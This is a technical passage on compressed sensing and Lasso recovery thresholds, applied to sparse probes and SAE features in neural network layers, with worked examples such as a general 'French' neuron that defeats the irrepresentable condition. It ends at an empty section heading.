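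The second route started from a practical problem: standard solvers for basis pursuit were slow on images with a million pixels. Iterative thresholding is much cheaper. It begins with an estimate of zero, computes the residual z (the part of y not yet explained), adds Xᵀz to the estimate, and shrinks every entry toward zero by a fixed amount, setting the small ones to exactly zero. But this method needs more measurements than basis pursuit. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, removed the disadvantage by changing the residual to

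z = y − Xβ̂ + (m/n)·z_previous,

where β̂ is the current estimate and m the number of its nonzero entries. They derived the extra term from belief propagation, a method for inference on graphs, and named the algorithm approximate message passing.

The extra term makes the algorithm's error predictable. Before each thresholding step, the vector β̂ + Xᵀz behaves like the true β plus independent Gaussian noise, whose variance is the total squared error of β̂ divided by n. If the threshold is a times the standard deviation of that noise, one can compute the error after the step, and from it the noise in the next step. Donoho and colleagues call this recursion, which tracks a single number, state evolution. Once the noise is small compared with the nonzero entries, a true nonzero entry contributes 1 + a² times the noise variance to the squared error, and a true zero contributes 2[(1 + a²)Φ(−a)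 − aφ(a)] times it. These are the two terms that made up the statistical dimension. With the best choice of a, each pass therefore multiplies the squared error by D/n, so the error shrinks to zero only if n > D. In the 4,096-neuron example, this factor is 0.57 with 500 active features and 0.94 with 1,000.

State evolution also explains the relation that Kabashima and colleagues found. The right-hand side of that relation is the fraction of the p entries that pass the threshold, which include all k true ones and the zeros that noise lifts above it. Recovery breaks down when the number of entries that pass equals the number of measurements. At the limit for 4,096 neurons, the 1,095 active features and about 3,000 false ones pass.

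In the 2009 paper, the agreement with the polytope curve was a numerical finding, exact to the precision of the computation, and treating the noise as Gaussian was a well-tested heuristic. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) then proved that state evolution holds for large matrices with independent Gaussian entries.

### Typical vectors, all vectors and nonnegative vectors

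The curve applies when β is fixed before X is drawn. If a single matrix must recover every k-sparse vector, the limit is lower, because losing even a tiny share of the faces means losing a huge number of them. The polytope figure of 694 active features for 4,096 neurons is a guarantee of this stricter kind.

For decoding, the limit for typical vectors looks like the relevant one, since nobody picks the active features to defeat the decoder. β can have a great deal of structure, with features that come in groups and some far more common than others, as long as X is independent of that structure. This independence is doubtful in a neural network, because training shapes the feature directions in response to which features occur together, as Elhage and colleagues saw in their toy networks. The combinations that occur in practice could therefore be easier or harder to decode than typical ones.

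Knowing the signs helps. If no entry of β is negative, one can minimize the sum of the entries among nonnegative solutions only. In the three-neuron example this recovers all six pairs of positive features, including the pair of features 1 and 2 that ended in a tie. The threshold for large problems follows from the earlier formula by dropping the factor 2 in front of φ(a) and Φ(−a), because noise can now create a false positive in only one direction:

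δ = φ(a) / (a + φ(a) − aΦ(−a)), ε = (φ(a) − aΦ(−a)) / (a + φ(a) − aΦ(−a)).

At δ = 0.25 this raises k/n from 0.27 to 0.37, or from about 1,095 active features to about 1,500. The advantage fades when δ is very small, because both curves then approach 1/(2 ln(1/δ)), as Donoho and colleagues found. Feature activities are plausibly nonnegative, and in an SAE the ReLU makes them so. Probe weights can have either sign, so the lower curve applies to them.

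### Matrices that are not Gaussian

Whether basis pursuit succeeds depends on X only through its null space. So any random matrix whose null space has a uniformly random orientation has exactly the Gaussian threshold, whatever the distribution of its entries. Kabashima and colleagues used the replica method to obtain the same result for a family of rotationally random matrices.

Donoho and Tanner tested whether the curve also held for matrices without this symmetry. They solved 2,948,000 optimization problems, which took 6.8 years of processor time. Their eight non-Gaussian families included matrices of random zeros and ones, matrices made mostly of zeros, and random rows of a cosine transform, which resemble an MRI scanner's measurements. They compared each family's success rate with that of Gaussian matrices of the same size. By eye, the 50% success lines for p = 1,600 all lay on the theoretical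 curves, for both signed and nonnegative vectors.

In statistical tests, Donoho and Tanner found that success rates at finite sizes differed systematically from the Gaussian ones, by an amount that shrank roughly as 1/√p. The largest deviations came from very sparse matrices at p = 200, where some columns were linearly dependent by chance, and these deviations had mostly disappeared at p = 1,600. The two concluded that the matrix families share a limit but differ at any given size.

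Donoho and Tanner also report the same thresholds for some point sets chosen deterministically, though all eight families in the large experiment have a random ingredient. Nobody had a theory of which matrices follow the curve. A matrix of all ones doesn't, and for nonnegative vectors some special matrices do better than the curve. Donoho and Tanner remark that their examples all seem to have some "orthogonality" or "weak independence". Learned feature directions may lack this property, and so may the columns of a probing problem, where neurons fire together. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of a Typical Reconstruction Limit of Compressed Sensing* (2010) notes that the threshold can change when a matrix is not rotationally invariant, for instance when a signal is sparse in terms of non-orthogonal directions.

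### Noise

With noise of fixed variance σ² in every measurement, exact recovery is impossible at any δ below 1, and the useful quantity is the size of the error. For the Lasso, state evolution supplies it. In a theorem that covers independent Gaussian entries as a special case, Huang shows that each entry of the Lasso solution behaves like the true entry plus Gaussian noise of variance τ², shrunk toward zero by a multiple of τ. The variance τ² is larger than σ², because the errors in all the other entries add to the noise. If the columns of X have length about one, the nonzero entries are far above the noise, and λ has its best value, the equation for τ² reduces to

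τ² = σ² / (1 − D/n).

In the 4,096-neuron example, this is 2.3σ² with 500 active features and 16σ² with 1,000, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1,095. The same threshold is therefore the point where the Lasso's sensitivity to noise becomes unbounded, so a layer operating just below it is of little practical use.

An estimate with a small error can also have the wrong support. With 500 active features, the λ that minimizes the squared error shrinks each entry by 1.57τ. Gaussian noise exceeds that level in magnitude about 12% of the time, so the Lasso would give nonzero values to about 1,800 of the 15,884 absent features.

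## Selecting the right inputs when inputs are correlated, from 2006

With 500 active features, the Lasso solution at the λ that minimized squared error included about 1,800 absent features. When the columns of X are independent, a larger λ and enough measurements remove such errors. Correlated inputs cause another kind of error, which persists at every λ and every sample size. This error matters most in probing, where researchers make a probe sparse to learn which neurons the label depends on.

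Two groups independently worked out when this error occurs. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, called their criterion the irrepresentable condition. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, were trying to find which variables in a large collection depend directly on each other. They called essentially the same criterion neighborhood stability.

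### The irrepresentable condition

Let the rows of X be n labeled tokens, and scale every column to variance 1. Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is then the sample covariance. Because n will vary, it is convenient to divide the squared error by n, so that the Lasso minimizes

(1/2n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁.

At the minimum, no small change to a single weight can lower this sum. For a selected input, the average product of the input with the residual must therefore equal λ times the sign of its weight. For an unselected input, the average product must lie between −λ and λ.

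Suppose the Lasso has found the right support S with the right signs, collected in a list s of +1s and −1s, and ignore the noise for now. The requirement for the selected inputs is then

Σ̂_SS(β_S − β̂_S) = λs.

The Lasso weights fall short of the true ones by λΣ̂_SS⁻¹s, and the residual is the part of the label that this shrinkage left unexplained. An irrelevant input j that correlates with the relevant inputs may also correlate with this remainder. Its average product with the residual is λΣ̂_jSΣ̂_SS⁻¹s, which must not exceed λ in absolute value. Dividing by λ gives

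|Σ̂_jS Σ̂_SS⁻¹ s| ≤ 1 for every j outside S.

λ has dropped out, and more data only make Σ̂ more accurate. If the inequality fails for the true covariance Σ, the correct support therefore cannot be the Lasso solution, whatever λ is.

We can call the left-hand side the irrepresentable value of input j. It is the sum of signed least-squares coefficients for predicting input j from the relevant inputs, as in Tropp's exact recovery condition. Basis pursuit can succeed even when that condition fails. Without noise, we can let λ shrink to zero, and the weight on the irrelevant input shrinks with it, but noisy data require a λ large enough to keep out inputs that match the noise by chance.

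Zhao and Yu's strong condition requires every value to be at most 1 − η for some fixed η > 0, while their weak condition only requires values below 1. For fixed p and k, they proved that the strong condition is enough for the Lasso to find the support and signs with probability approaching one, and that the weak condition is necessary. If a value exceeds 1, the Lasso can succeed only when the noise happens to push input j's correlation with the residual in the right direction. That happens on at most about half of data sets, even if someone who knows the answer picks the best λ for each. Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed that, in this case, the probability of avoiding false selections tends to zero when λ is large enough to exclude unrelated inputs reliably.

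With Gaussian noise, the sufficiency result also covers cases where p grows much faster than n. Zhao and Yu could not prove necessity in that setting.

### A general French neuron

Take three neurons with variance 1. Neuron 1 responds to French nouns, neuron 2 to French verbs, and neuron 3 to French in general. Let neurons 1 and 2 be independent, and let neuron 3 have a correlation of 0.6 with each, so that

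x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + e,

where e is independent of x₁ and x₂ and has variance 0.28. The label is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The irrepresentable value of neuron 3 is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the Lasso selects it although the label does not depend on it once neurons 1 and 2 are known. If the label is x₁ − x₂ plus noise, the value is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the Lasso leaves neuron 3 out.

In the limit of unlimited data, one can solve the first case by hand:

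| λ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

As λ falls, neuron 3 enters first, at λ = 1.2. Neurons 1 and 2 enter at 0.7, and neuron 3 stays selected at all smaller values of λ above zero, so no such λ selects neurons 1 and 2 alone. This happens because one unit of weight on neuron 3 replaces 0.6 units on each of the others, which reduces the l1 norm by 0.2 but adds error from e. The added error grows with the square of the weight on neuron 3, while the reduction in the norm grows in proportion to the weight, so a small enough weight always lowers the objective.

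Zhao and Yu ran a similar experiment with 1,000 samples and coefficients of 2/3 in place of 0.6. When both relevant weights were positive, the Lasso selected the third input first and never dropped it. When their signs differed, the Lasso selected exactly the two relevant inputs at a suitable λ.

The example assumes that noun and verb neurons fire independently, which is unlikely since both fire on French text. If their correlation is c, the value for neuron 3 falls to 1.2/(1 + c), and the condition holds once c exceeds 0.2. The two specific neurons then share some information, so using the general neuron reduces the penalty less. Correlation between relevant inputs can also make the condition fail. With c = 0.7, a label of x₁ − x₂, and a third neuron correlated 0.6 and 0.2 with the first two, the value is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.7) = 1.33, which is above the limit of 1.

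The more relevant inputs there are, the less correlated an irrelevant input has to be with each of them for the Lasso to select it. In *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, Javanmard and Montanari (2013) consider k independent relevant inputs with positive weights and one irrelevant input that has correlation r with each of them. The Lasso selects the irrelevant input when r > 1/k. For example, if a label depends on ten specialized neurons, the Lasso also selects a general neuron whose correlation with each of them is only slightly above 0.1.

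To find out how often the condition holds, Zhao and Yu generated random covariance matrices and made all the relevant weights positive. The correlations were those that arise by chance in p samples of p independent variables, typically about 0.06 for p = 256. With 32 relevant inputs out of 256, the condition held in 19.5% of 1,000 draws, and with 64 it held in none. Even correlations this small can therefore violate the condition when many inputs are relevant. In another simulation, with n = 100, p = 32 and k = 5, they computed 1 minus the largest value for each of 100 designs and compared it with the Lasso's success. Some λ nearly always gave the right signs when this difference was above 0.2, but hardly any run succeeded at any λ when it was below −0.3.

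The condition still holds under some kinds of correlation. Zhao and Yu show that it holds if the inputs lie in a row and correlation shrinks exponentially with distance, so that two inputs at distance d have correlation r^d for a fixed r between −1 and 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann use a graph of the inputs and the label that connects two variables if they remain correlated after accounting for all the others. They show that for Gaussian variables that are not nearly redundant, the condition holds whenever this graph has no cycles. The graph for the French example has a cycle, which runs from the label to neuron 1, neuron 3, neuron 2 and back.

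### How many labeled tokens the Lasso needs

Independent inputs also correlate by accident in a finite sample, so the irrepresentable values computed from the sample are not zero. Suppose all p inputs are independent and Gaussian. The sample value of each irrelevant input then behaves like a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance k/(n − k − 1). The largest of p − k such numbers is about √(2 log(p − k)) standard deviations above zero. It stays below 1 if

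n > 2k log(p − k) + k + 1.

Wainwright proved in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (2006; journal version 2009) that this is a sharp threshold for large problems. The Lasso almost certainly fails below it, but above it a suitable λ gives the right support and signs with probability approaching one. In his simulations with up to 512 unknowns, success rates rose steeply around the predicted point.

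For k = 10 and p = 16,384, the first term is 194 and the total is about 205 samples. Without noise, basis pursuit would need about 100 measurements to recover such a vector exactly. The theorem also requires λ to be well above σ√(log(p − k)/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the smallest relevant weight to be well above λ. At 205 samples, σ√(log(p − k)/n) is 0.22σ, so recovering weights much smaller than σ would require more samples.

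The gap between exact recovery without noise and support recovery with noise is wider when k is large. With 4,096 measurements of 16,384 unknowns, basis pursuit could recover about 1,095 nonzero entries without noise, while the formula for support recovery with noise gives a limit of about 200. If k and n both grow in proportion to p, Wainwright's theorem rules out support recovery, however small the noise.

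When inputs are correlated, the values no longer fluctuate around zero. An input with a value of 1 − η in the population has only the margin η left for sampling fluctuations, which shrink like 1/√n. The required number of samples therefore grows like 1/η². Wainwright's sufficient condition multiplies the main term by

C_max/(η²C_min),

where C_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ and C_min the smallest eigenvalue of its block for the relevant inputs. A margin of 0.5 raises 194 samples to at least 776, and a margin of 0.1 raises them to at least 19,400. These figures are upper bounds on the need. If only one irrelevant input comes close to the limit, only its own fluctuation matters. For k = 10 and a value of 0.8, two standard deviations fit into the margin at about 1,000 samples, where the general factor would ask for more than 4,800.

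When the margin is small, the Lasso can need many more samples. Suppose every pair of neurons has correlation r and the k relevant neurons all have positive weights. The value in the irrepresentable condition is then kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is always below 1, so the Lasso finds the right support given enough samples. But for r = 0.6 and k = 10 the value is 0.94, and repeating the calculation behind Wainwright's threshold with this covariance gives about 3,400 samples, 17 times as many as for independent neurons.

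All these figures count independent rows. Tokens from the same document are worth less.

### Logistic regression

Most probes are classifiers, and logistic regression replaces the squared error with a loss based on predicted probabilities. If q is the probability that the true weights assign to a token, the curvature of this loss gives the token a weight of q(1 − q). The covariance matrix in the irrepresentable condition becomes

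Q = E[q(1 − q)xxᵀ],

and the condition bounds Q_jSQ_SS⁻¹s in the same way. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, proved a selection theorem of this kind. They studied networks of binary variables in which the probability of each variable, given all the others, is a logistic function of its neighbors. Finding the neighbors is then a sparse logistic regression. They require the condition for every combination of signs and show that a number of samples proportional to k³ log p is enough. The exponent falls to 2 if the condition holds for the sample version of Q. Unlike Wainwright's formula, these are sufficient numbers rather than thresholds.

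The French example gives the same result for a classifier. Since q depends only on x₁ and x₂, and e is independent of both, the least-squares coefficients for predicting x₃ are 0.6 and 0.6 under any such weighting, so the value is again 1.2.

In real activations, neurons 1 and 3 might fire together on plainly French text but not on mixed or ambiguous text. The ordinary covariance matrix would then give a misleading value for the pair, because it counts every token equally. One should instead weight each token by q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q = 0.5 and about 0.001 when q = 0.999, so a hundred borderline tokens count for more than ten thousand clear ones. In practice, these weights come from the fitted probe and inherit its errors.

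### Estimation and prediction need less

At λ = 0.1, the Lasso weights in the French example are (0.86, 0.86, 0.07). The support is wrong, but the weights are close to the true (1, 1, 0), and the probe explains about 99% of the variance of x₁ + x₂. A weaker condition than the one for recovering the support accounts for the weights being close.

Let v = β̂ − β be the error, and split it as before into v_S on the support and v_R elsewhere. Choose λ at least twice as large as the largest average product of the noise with any input. The Lasso objective is no larger at β̂ than at β, and working out that comparison gives two inequalities:

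‖v_R‖₁ ≤ 3‖v_S‖₁ and ‖Xv‖²/n ≤ 3λ‖v_S‖₁.

The first says that the error lies mostly on the true support. The restricted eigenvalue condition requires, for all such v and some κ > 0,

‖Xv‖²/n ≥ κ‖v‖².

Combining these gives ‖v‖ ≤ 3λ√k/κ. For the usual λ, proportional to σ√(log p/n), the squared error is at most a constant times σ²k log p/n. Javanmard and Montanari credit this bound to Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov.

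Inputs can be correlated as long as no sparse-like combination of them nearly cancels. In the French example, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 0.15, so κ is about 0.15 or more in large samples. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.95 give κ = 0.05, so the bound on the weights is looser but still holds.

Nobody can check the condition directly for a large sample matrix, but for random rows it carries over from Σ. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu proved in 2010 that for Gaussian rows and columns of variance 1, with high probability,

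‖Xv‖/√n ≥ ¼‖Σ^½v‖ − 9√(log p/n)‖v‖₁ for every v.

For errors that satisfy the first inequality above, ‖v‖₁ is at most 4√k‖v‖, so the subtracted term becomes too small to cancel the main term once n exceeds a multiple of k log p. Rudelson and Zhou extended such results to many non-Gaussian distributions. The constants are again large. With k = 10 and p = 16,384, the inequality gives no useful bound with fewer than about two million samples, even for independent inputs.

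*The Lasso error is bounded iff its active set size is bounded* (Bellec, 2025) gives a rougher check that doesn't require knowing β. It applies to large problems with Gaussian inputs, n and p of similar size, and the eigenvalues of Σ bounded above and below. In these problems, the Lasso's error stays bounded exactly when the number of selected inputs stays clearly below n. One can therefore discard any λ at which the Lasso selects nearly as many inputs as there are samples.

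Predicting the label requires even weaker conditions. If λ is at least as large as the largest average product of the noise with an input, the average squared prediction error on the sample is at most 4λ‖β‖₁, however correlated the inputs are. The bound holds even when two columns are identical, in which case no method could tell which of them matters. It is useful only when ‖β‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the true weights, is moderate.

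These results undermine cross-validation as a way of choosing λ. This common method fits the Lasso on part of the data, measures its prediction error on the rest, and keeps the λ that predicts best. Meinshausen and Bühlmann examined an easy case for selection, in which the target correlates with a single input and all other variables are independent. As the number of variables and samples grows, the λ that is best for prediction selects the wrong set with probability approaching one. This λ is small enough to avoid shrinking the relevant weight too much, so the Lasso also selects noise variables. A larger λ predicts slightly worse but selects the right set.

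They proposed a λ that keeps the probability of wrongly joining two unconnected groups of variables below a chosen level. In a simulated graph of 1,000 variables with 600 observations, this rule found 1,109 of the 1,747 edges and added only two false ones. The rule doesn't limit the probability of false edges within a connected group, and the general French neuron is in such a group.

### Checking the support of a fitted probe

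The irrepresentable values are easy to compute for a candidate support S. The calculation starts by scaling the columns to variance 1 and taking the signs s from a least-squares or logistic fit on S. It then solves the k × k system Σ̂_SS u = s, averages the product of X_S u with each column outside S, and compares the largest absolute average with 1. Most of the computation is one pass over the data, even with many thousands of neurons.

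A value above 1 means that the Lasso could not be relied on to find S if S were the true support with these signs. If a Lasso probe returned exactly S anyway, either it found the true support by luck or S is not the true support.

We can conclude much less from a value below 1, because the test assumes that S is the true support and can't establish that it is. In the French example, the Lasso at λ = 1 returns a probe that uses only neuron 3. With {3} as the candidate support, neurons 1 and 2 each have a value of 0.6, so the wrong support passes the test easily. Javanmard and Montanari point out that, without noise, the support that the Lasso selects for small λ always satisfies the inequality, whether or not it is the true one.

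Sampling error also affects the result. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, each irrelevant input's value fluctuates by about 0.1 even when all inputs are independent, and the largest of 16,374 such values is about 0.44, so a maximum of that size is not evidence of correlation. The values also depend on the tokens in the data set. Replacing random text with French text changes Σ̂, as in the politician probes of Gurnee and colleagues, and can turn a failure into a pass. No computation on the recorded columns can reveal a relevant input that is missing from them.

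### Alternatives to the Lasso and their costs

In the French example, the error comes from shrinkage. According to Zhao and Yu, the Lasso shrinks the relevant weights too much and selects correlated irrelevant inputs to compensate. The simplest solution is to avoid shrinkage. If there are more tokens than neurons, a researcher can estimate every weight without bias by ordinary least squares, then discard the weights below a threshold. Zhao and Yu note that in large samples this selects the right inputs whatever the correlations, provided no input is an exact combination of the others. In their simulations with large samples, the Lasso did no better than thresholding even when the irrepresentable condition held, though it seemed to have an advantage with small samples. Correlation still makes the least-squares estimates less precise. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.95, the variance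 of each estimated weight is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the same precision takes about ten times as many tokens.

When p exceeds n, the Lasso can first reduce the number of inputs. Javanmard and Montanari analyze the Gauss-Lasso, a two-stage method that runs the Lasso, refits by least squares on the inputs it selected, and keeps the k largest weights. In the French example, the Lasso selects all three neurons, the refit gives weights close to (1, 1, 0), and the last step removes neuron 3. In their example with k relevant inputs, the method works for r up to nearly 1/√k, the largest correlation possible, except in a narrow gap just below 1/k that the proof does not cover. For k = 10, the largest possible correlation is 0.32, and the Lasso alone fails above 0.1. The user must supply k, and the irrepresentable condition must still hold for the larger set of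 inputs that the first stage selects.

The adaptive Lasso, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, divides each input's l1 penalty by the absolute value of a preliminary estimate of its weight. If the estimates are (0.86, 0.86, 0.07), the penalty per unit of weight is about twelve times as large for neuron 3 as for the others, which more than cancels its advantage. However, if a relevant input's preliminary estimate is zero, its penalty is infinite and the method cannot select it. Javanmard and Montanari note that the guarantees for the adaptive Lasso and the Bolasso, a resampling method, apply only when p stays fixed while n grows.

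The elastic net adds a multiple of the squared weights to the l1 penalty. Ramezanali, Mitra and Sengupta (2018), in *Critical behavior and universality classes for an algorithmic phase transition*, credit Zou and Hastie with showing that it tends to keep or drop highly correlated inputs together. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 and the label equals the first. With λ = 0.1, the Lasso gives them weights of 0.9 and 0. Adding a squared penalty of the same strength changes the weights to 0.59 and 0.26. Keeping correlated neurons together is useful to a researcher who wants a list of candidates for later experiments, but it does not correct the support. Ramezanali and colleagues describe the general drawback as fewer exact zeros and more shrinkage. In the French example, the elastic net selects neuron 3 whenever it selects the other two, because the extra shrinkage leaves more of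 the label for neuron 3 to explain.

Best-subset selection drops the penalty and looks for the k inputs with the smallest squared error. With k = 2 it finds neurons 1 and 2, which explain all of the label except the noise. With k = 1 it chooses neuron 3, which explains 72% of the variance of x₁ + x₂, against 50% for either of the others, so the best single neuron is not one of the best two. A greedy search that starts with neuron 3 and adds one neuron at a time explains only 78% of that variance at k = 2 and never finds the right pair. Even an exact search can choose the wrong neurons if k is wrong.

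Zhao and Yu note that subset searches with a suitable rule for choosing k are always consistent but require too much computation for moderate p. Integer programming has since made exact searches feasible for some larger problems, including the optimal sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues. In simulations that Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani published in 2017, however, best-subset selection tended to predict better than the Lasso when the noise was weak and worse when it was strong.

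Two other methods try to limit the number of false selections. Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann published in 2010, runs the Lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the inputs that it selects in more than a chosen share π of the runs. If each run selects m inputs on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

m²/((2π − 1)p).

For m = 50, p = 16,384 and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.19. It assumes that all irrelevant inputs are equally likely to enter, which is false for a general French neuron. Since the irrepresentable value does not depend on sample size, the Lasso selects neuron 3 in nearly every half of the data, so the neuron looks stable. Two near-duplicate neurons may instead split the selections, so that neither reaches 90%.

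A variant called the randomized Lasso also varies the penalties. Suppose that in each run, each neuron's penalty doubles with probability one half. For small λ, neurons 1 and 2 are selected in every run, while neuron 3 drops out if its own penalty doubles and at least one of the other two penalties does not. Neuron 3 is therefore selected in only 62.5% of runs, so a threshold of 90% removes it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomized Lasso can find the right support in cases where the ordinary Lasso cannot.

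Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, add a synthetic copy of every input. Each copy has the same covariances with the other inputs as its original, but is made without using the label. An irrelevant input is then as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of copies that score higher than their originals can be used to estimate the number of false selections. The method keeps the expected share of false selections below a chosen level, whatever the correlations among the inputs. A selection is false if the input adds no information about the label once all the others are known, which is the right definition for neuron 3.

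This protection reduces statistical power. When inputs are strongly correlated, a valid copy must closely resemble its original. In the simplest construction, the correlation between the two is 0.70 in the French example and 0.90 for a pair of neurons with r = 0.95. A relevant neuron is then harder to distinguish from its copy. The original method also needs at least twice as many samples as inputs to build these copies. A 2018 version removes this limit but assumes that the distribution of the inputs is known. The standard selection rule is also a problem for very sparse probes, because to keep the share of false selections below 10%, it must select at least ten inputs or none. It would therefore never report just neurons 1 and 2.

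### What a change of variables can and cannot repair

Preconditioning means applying a linear change of variables to the inputs before running the Lasso. It removes some of the Lasso's failures, including the one that Candès and Plan built from pairs of nearly parallel columns with large opposite coefficients. For two neurons with a correlation of 0.98 and weights of 50 and −50, the combined contribution has variance 100, and the bound 4λ‖β‖₁ on the prediction error does not help because ‖β‖₁ is 100. If one replaces the two neurons with their sum and their difference, each scaled to variance 1, the contribution becomes 10 times the scaled difference, which the Lasso finds easily.

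For Gaussian inputs with any covariance, searching over all supports predicts well with on the order of k log p samples. No known efficient algorithm comes close to that in general. In *On the Power of Preconditioning in Sparse Linear Regression* (2021), Kelner, Koehler, Meka and Rohatgi proved that a preconditioned Lasso comes close if the dependency graph of the inputs has low treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. This holds even when some combinations of inputs almost cancel, a case that Meinshausen and Bühlmann's result for graphs without cycles excludes.

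They also constructed covariances for which no preconditioner is good enough. Their lower bound for a graph of treewidth t is of order t^(1/20), which is tiny for realistic sizes. It also shows only that each preconditioner fails on some sparse vector, so trying several might still have worked. In 2022 the four closed this gap with a covariance and a single distribution of sparse vectors on which every Lasso with an invertible preconditioner fails with high probability, unless the number of samples grows in proportion to p.

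These theorems concern one family of algorithms and covariances built to be difficult. Whether the covariances of real activations are similarly hard is unknown. In a layer with superposition, each feature direction typically involves many neurons, so the dependency graph is probably dense and the guarantee for low treewidth is unlikely to apply. For a probe on 4,096 neurons, a researcher can avoid the problem by labeling many more tokens than there are neurons and using least squares. Labeling enough tokens to do this is rarely practical for a probe on millions of SAE features.

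## How correlation moves the recovery threshold, from 2010

When the data are noisy, a general French neuron can make the Lasso select the wrong inputs at every λ and every sample size. Correlation does much less harm to exact recovery from noiseless data. For independent Gaussian inputs, the recovery threshold depends only on n/p and k/p. For correlated inputs, it also depends on the covariance matrix Σ and the signs of the nonzero entries. Correlation usually shifts the threshold only slightly, unless some inputs are near-duplicates.

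### Dependence between measurements

Takeda and Kabashima (2010), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Compressed Sensing Utilizing Correlated Compression Matrix*, studied Gaussian matrices with correlation between rows and within each row. Their formula for the threshold, which they derived with the replica method, does not depend on the correlation between rows.

A two-line proof gives the same result for any matrix. Write X = AZ, where Z has independent rows and A is an invertible n × n matrix that mixes them. Then

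AZβ′ = AZβ if and only if Zβ′ = Zβ.

Basis pursuit therefore chooses from the same set of vectors with or without the mixing, and returns the same one. The mixing can change the result only if it is not invertible, as when one measurement exactly repeats another and adds no equation.

When measurements are noisy, undoing the mixing amplifies some of the noise. For example, suppose every feature contributes to two neurons in nearly the same proportion, so that their signals, each with unit variance, have a correlation of 0.98. Each neuron also has independent noise of variance σ². The sum and difference of the two measurements are uncorrelated. After both are rescaled to unit signal variance, the sum has noise variance σ²/1.98, or about 0.5σ², and the difference has σ²/0.02, or 50σ², so the pair provides one good measurement and one that is nearly useless.

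The same applies to a thousand tokens from ten documents. If the labels were an exact linear function of the activations, these tokens would provide a thousand equations. But real labels deviate from that function, so the small differences between tokens from the same document add little information. Undoing the mixing preserves accuracy only if the noise is mixed in the same way as the signal.

### Correlation between neighboring inputs

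Setting u = Σ^½β replaces X with a matrix whose entries are independent, but it moves the correlation within each row into the objective, so basis pursuit must minimize ‖Σ^(−½)u‖₁ instead of ‖u‖₁.

Takeda and Kabashima arranged the inputs in a ring and gave each pair of neighbors a correlation of r, with all other pairs uncorrelated. The largest possible r is 0.5, at which Σ stops being invertible. With half of the entries nonzero, the required n/p rises from 0.8312 for independent inputs to about 0.8406 at r = 0.5, an increase of roughly 1%. They saw no change below r = 0.4. They also ran basis pursuit on 100,000 random problems at each of several sizes and extrapolated to a limit of 0.8402. They drew the nonzero entries from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so positive and negative signs were equally common, which affects the result.

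Takeda and Kabashima (2010), in *Statistical mechanical assessment of a reconstruction limit of compressed sensing*, used the replica method, which does not prove its results, to predict the recovery threshold for signals that stay constant most of the time. The differences between successive values of such a signal are sparse, and recovering them is the same as basis pursuit with strongly correlated columns. The method's assumption that all copies of the system behave alike looked wrong here, because the check for stability against differences between the copies failed every time. The predicted threshold was still close to the one in their experiments, and they speculated that it was at least a good approximation.

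For Gaussian measurements, we can remove the doubt by rewriting the equations in both papers as the condition for minimizing an average squared distance to a cone. *Living on the edge* computes the threshold through this minimization, without using replicas.

### The threshold for a general covariance

Huang used a message-passing argument to prove a formula for the threshold. The formula applies when the rows of X are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance Σ, there is no noise, and p grows with n/p and k/p fixed. The eigenvalues of Σ must also stay between two positive constants, and certain averages must converge. Both conditions hold, for example, if Σ is block diagonal with blocks of bounded size that are not close to singular.

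Let S be the support of β and s its signs. Draw a Gaussian vector ξ with covariance Σ, fix a number a ≥ 0, and find the vector v that minimizes

½vᵀΣv − ξᵀv + a(Σ_{i in S} sᵢvᵢ + Σ_{i not in S} |vᵢ|).

(The Σ with a subscript is a sum.) The threshold is

δ = minₐ (1/p) E[vᵀΣv].

The vector v describes the error of an estimate close to β, in units of the remaining noise. A small change to a nonzero entry cannot reverse its sign, so it changes the l1 norm by sᵢvᵢ, while any change to a zero entry raises the norm by |vᵢ|. The threshold therefore depends on the signs of the nonzero entries but not on their sizes.

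Let A contain the support and every other position where v is nonzero, and extend s to those positions with the signs of v. Setting the derivative to zero gives

vᵀΣv = (ξ_A − a s_A)ᵀ Σ_AA⁻¹ (ξ_A − a s_A).

If Σ is the identity, this gives back the threshold for independent inputs.

To prove the formula, Huang generalized approximate message passing by replacing Xᵀz with Σ⁻¹Xᵀz. Near the true β, each pass multiplies the squared error by E[vᵀΣv]/n, so the error vanishes only above the threshold. The algorithm requires Σ, which is usually unknown, and Huang intended it for the proof rather than practical use.

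He summarizes the signs by the difference between the shares of positive and negative entries among the nonzero ones. This one number is enough if the nonzero entries and their signs are scattered at random over the inputs. Otherwise, the threshold also depends on which correlated inputs are active together.

To test the formula, Huang ran basis pursuit with p = 500 and inputs whose correlation was 0.5 between neighbors and shrank exponentially with distance. For each of 31 values of k/p, he solved 100 random problems at each n/p in a series and fitted the n/p at which half succeeded. These points lay close to the predicted curve, both when the entries had balanced signs and when they were all positive.

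He also evaluated the formula for other covariances. In blocks of two inputs with balanced signs, correlation barely changed the threshold. When all nonzero entries had the same sign, positive correlation reduced the number of measurements needed and negative correlation increased it. These shifts grew with block length up to about 20, then leveled off.

### Two active inputs

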